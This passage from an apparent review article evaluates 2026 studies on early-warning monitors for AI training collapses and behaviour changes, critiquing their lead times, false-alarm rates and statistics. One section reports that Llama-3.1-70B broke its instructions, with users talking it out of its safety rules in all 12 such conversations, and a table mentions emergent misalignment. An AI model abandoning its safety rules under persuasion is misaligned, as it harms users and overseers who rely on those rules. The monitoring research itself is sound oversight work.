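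The evidence for the 15 steps is thin. Verma's summary lists one of the four runs only as failed, one as crashed or unstable, one as running out of memory at about step 213, and one as having learned nothing by about step 250. It's unclear how many had a reward that rose and then collapsed. Verma gives no false-alarm rate, although a version of the agent that trained successfully would have been a natural comparison. An agent that learned to research hard questions more thoroughly might also cross the 1.5 limit.

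Whether this is an early warning depends on which change matters. A developer who cares about the reward gets 15 steps of warning before it changes. An operator who cares about behaviour gets no advance warning, because the agent's behaviour has already changed when it starts making erratic numbers of searches. Researchers could use the same logs to test for critical slowing down. If the variance and autocorrelation of the number of searches rose before the average did, that would be an earlier sign.

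In *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, Kalinowski (2026) fine-tuned three small language models for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, to judge how similar two sentences are. After each epoch, Kalinowski linked the models' embeddings of each sentence to their nearest neighbours and examined the shape of the resulting network. A collapse index combined counts of the network's separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces with measures of how much of the structure had changed since the previous epoch and how easily its loops could break.

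In two of the models, the index rose about four or five epochs before performance dropped. In the third, the average lead was about three epochs, but most of that came from a few unusual settings. On average, the index also reacted 1.4 epochs earlier than a simpler score of how evenly the embeddings used the available directions.

These leads come from comparing two curves at different time shifts, across many settings of the method. They do not come from an alarm with a fixed threshold, and there is no false-alarm rate. Kalinowski also standardised each part of the index within each run. If that calculation used later epochs, a live monitor could not do it the same way. The learning rate was 0.001, at least 20 times the usual rate for fine-tuning models of this kind, so the drops in performance may not resemble those in normal use. The index measures how much the structure changes from epoch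 to epoch, but a structure that recovers quickly can still change a lot if training pushes it hard.

### A world model that gave no warning

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a planner can test actions in simulation before choosing one. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained such models on 872 recorded attempts by people to land a spacecraft in a simple computer game. As training continued, the models' predictions on held-out recordings kept improving, but in five of eight runs the planner's landings became much worse. The runs used the same code and differed only in their random starting values. With one set of starting values, the planner's performance collapsed on one type of graphics card but was good on another.

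In the first version of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock reported that the collapse seemed to be tracked by the share of the model's reward prediction that depended on things future observations could reveal. This share had a correlation of −0.71 with the planner's score in the single run they had studied. In other runs, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

They also tested the measure as an alarm. Using the 19 runs they had at the time, they set a threshold for how far the measure could fall from its peak, then applied the same threshold to 13 later runs. The alarm caught two collapses, missed seven and went off falsely once. In the runs where the measure had a clear turning point and they could check the order, it usually turned 90 to 155 epochs after the planner's score did.

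The researchers then searched for a replacement among 27 measures, each summarised by its mean, final value, largest drop and trend. With 108 candidates and only 17 runs, some strong correlations were bound to appear by chance. To allow for this, they repeatedly shuffled the outcomes among the runs and recorded the strongest correlation after each shuffle. None of the 108 candidates beat this standard. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs, but in 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

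This is the most careful of the training studies, and its result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a warning in logs. It did not test for slowing, because none of the four summaries was a variance or an autocorrelation over time. Each run saved the model every five epochs for 500 epochs, giving 100 measurements. By the earlier estimates, comparing two windows of 50 measurements would detect a near doubling of the recovery time in only about a third of cases.

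Smolyanskiy and Shock think the measures failed because they used recorded flights, while the collapse developed over hundreds of steps in which the planner chose its own actions. Tests of an agent on stored inputs, such as the shop's old disputes, have the same limitation. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small amount of testing with the planner running in the game itself.

### Broken instructions in 26 conversations

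The most direct attempt to find slowing in a language model in use was a small exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In 14 conversations, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't". In another 12, the user tried to talk it out of its safety rules. The experimenter recorded activations from all 80 layers at every fifth turn up to turn 30.

The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations. In 20 of these the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. Critical slowing down predicts a rise in variance before such a change, but the experimenter looked for one and found none.

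The absence of a rise means very little, because the recordings could hardly have shown one. If a conversation breaks near turn 10, only the recording at turn 5 is clearly before the break. A single value has no variance over time, and detecting a rise in variance requires at least two windows with several values in each. Even a conversation that broke at turn 25 would have only four earlier recordings.

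The recordings are also too far apart to capture most of the slowing. If the model needs one turn to recover from a disturbance, the autocorrelation between recordings five turns apart is e^(−5), or 0.007. If the recovery time doubles to two turns, the autocorrelation rises only to 0.08.

Measuring the variance across conversations at turn 5 would not have solved the problem. With 14 conversations, the standard error of the variance is about 39%, so the variance would have to more than double to stand out from sampling noise. There would also be no earlier turn to compare it with.

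The long gaps also weaken the finding that the changes were sharp. Where that finding relies on the activations, a slide over three or four turns would look the same as a sudden jump. Even a sharp change could come from a single persuasive message rather than a bifurcation.

The experiment also tested whether the model's layers could be used to predict which conversations would break. Predictions based on the last few layers at turn 5 were right 71% of the time. This appears to mean 10 of the 14 contraction conversations, since all 12 safety conversations broke and so could not be used for this test. Nine of the 14 contraction conversations broke, so predicting a break every time would have been right 64% of the time. Predictions based on one pair of layers were right for 12 of the 14 (86%), but 80 layers make 3,160 possible pairs, and some pair would probably do this well by chance.

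A better test would record every turn in more conversations. Forty conversations would give 200 measurements from turns 1 to 5 and up to 200 more from turns 6 to 10. By the earlier estimates, that is roughly enough to detect a near doubling of the recovery time if most of the conversations break after turn 10.

### Curvature and variance across turns

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded activations at every turn, which avoids long gaps between recordings. They tested three language models on mathematics, programming, and customer service for an airline and a shop. They took each recording from one layer just after the model had read the user's message, then computed two measures from it.

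The temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between the latest change in the activations and the one before it. It is 1 if the activations keep moving in the same direction and −1 if they reverse direction exactly. The variance slope shows whether the activations recorded so far spread out or contract as the conversation gets longer.

In all six combinations of task and model compared, failed episodes had lower average curvature and a lower variance slope than successful ones. The difference in variance slope was not statistically significant for the airline tasks.

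Both differences go in the opposite direction from critical slowing down. In an AR(1) process with lag-one autocorrelation φ, the correlation between successive changes is

−(1 − φ)/2

For an AR(1) process, the curvature is −0.5 if φ is 0 and −0.05 if φ is 0.9, so slower recovery should raise it towards zero. In tasks other than programming, average curvature was 0.030 to 0.088 lower in failed episodes. If the activations followed an AR(1) process, φ would be 0.06 to 0.18 lower in those episodes, which would mean faster recovery. Slowing should also make the activations spread out more, not less.

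However, Liang and colleagues compared failed episodes with successful ones, not earlier and later parts of the same episode. A conversation that ends badly may have differed from the start because the task was harder. Failed episodes were also longer. To account for this, they took one measurement per turn, but the average over a longer episode still includes more late turns.

Liang and colleagues say their measures distinguish successful episodes from failed ones before the episodes end, and they plot both measures turn by turn for mathematics. But they do not mark when an episode starts to go wrong, so they cannot give a lead time, and they report no false-alarm rate. Their main results show that the measures separate finished successes from finished failures, but not that the measures warn of a coming change.

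They also used the measures to decide when a model should stop and reason at length before acting. The table shows the average success rate across the two kinds of customer service and two models.

| When the model reasons at length | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| On the first two turns only | 34.9% |
| Always | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when the variance slope is high | 38.1% |
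| First two turns, then when curvature is low | 39.4% |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier expects failure | 39.7% |

Liang and colleagues report a rise from 24.1% to 39.6%, using the better of the two measures in each setting. More than two thirds of that gain comes from reasoning on the first two turns, before either measure can be calculated. The curvature rule adds 4.5 percentage points, but its thresholds varied between settings, and for at least one setting they tried several values on the benchmark and reported the best. They did not test a rule that chose at random which later turns to reason on. A simpler rule made the model reason whenever a classifier predicted that its next action would be to look something up. In the shop tasks with the smaller model, this rule had a success rate of 39.3%, against 39.7%.

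The variance rule makes the model reason when the variance slope is high, even though failed episodes had lower slopes than successful ones. The rule still improves the results, which may be because the extra reasoning helps at many turns, whether or not a failure is coming.

### The studies side by side

In the table, "none given" under false alarms means that the study did not report a rate.

| System and change | Quantity measured | Slowing tested? | Lead time | False alarms | Compared with a simpler monitor |
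|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, delayed generalisation | Entropy of activations | No | 1,020 steps for the alarm; about 12,000 for forecasts, judged in hindsight | None given | Better than the size of the weights; no comparison with steps completed |
| Small transformers, loss spikes | Autocorrelation of the size of the weights | Partly; the direction of change was left open | Up to 500 updates | 2.34 per 10,000 updates | No better than the lowest recent loss |
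| Small transformers, loss spikes | Estimated number of independent quantities in the loss | No | Up to 500 updates | 2.44 per 10,000 updates | Foresaw 22 of 23 spikes; roughness foresaw all 23 |
| Fine-tuned language model, emergent misalignment | Gradient norm | No | Peak came before the behaviour change | None given | None |
| Search agent in training, fall in reward | Searches per question | No | About 15 training steps | None given | Earlier than the reward itself |
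| Three fine-tuned language models, drop in performance | Shape of the embeddings | No | About 4 to 5 epochs in two models; inconsistent in the third | None given | 1.4 epochs earlier than a simpler score |
| World models for a landing game, planner collapse | Share of reward prediction that observations can reveal | No | Usually none; 2 collapses caught and 7 missed | 1 in 13 runs | None of 108 other summaries worked |
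| Llama-3.1-70B in conversation, broken instructions | Variance of activations | Yes, but with too few recordings | None found | None given | Turn-5 prediction of breaks: 71%, against 64% for always predicting one |
| Language agents, failed tasks | Curvature and variance slope of activations | Not before an onset; differences ran opposite to slowing | None given | None given | Curvature rule added 4.5 points to reasoning on the first two turns |
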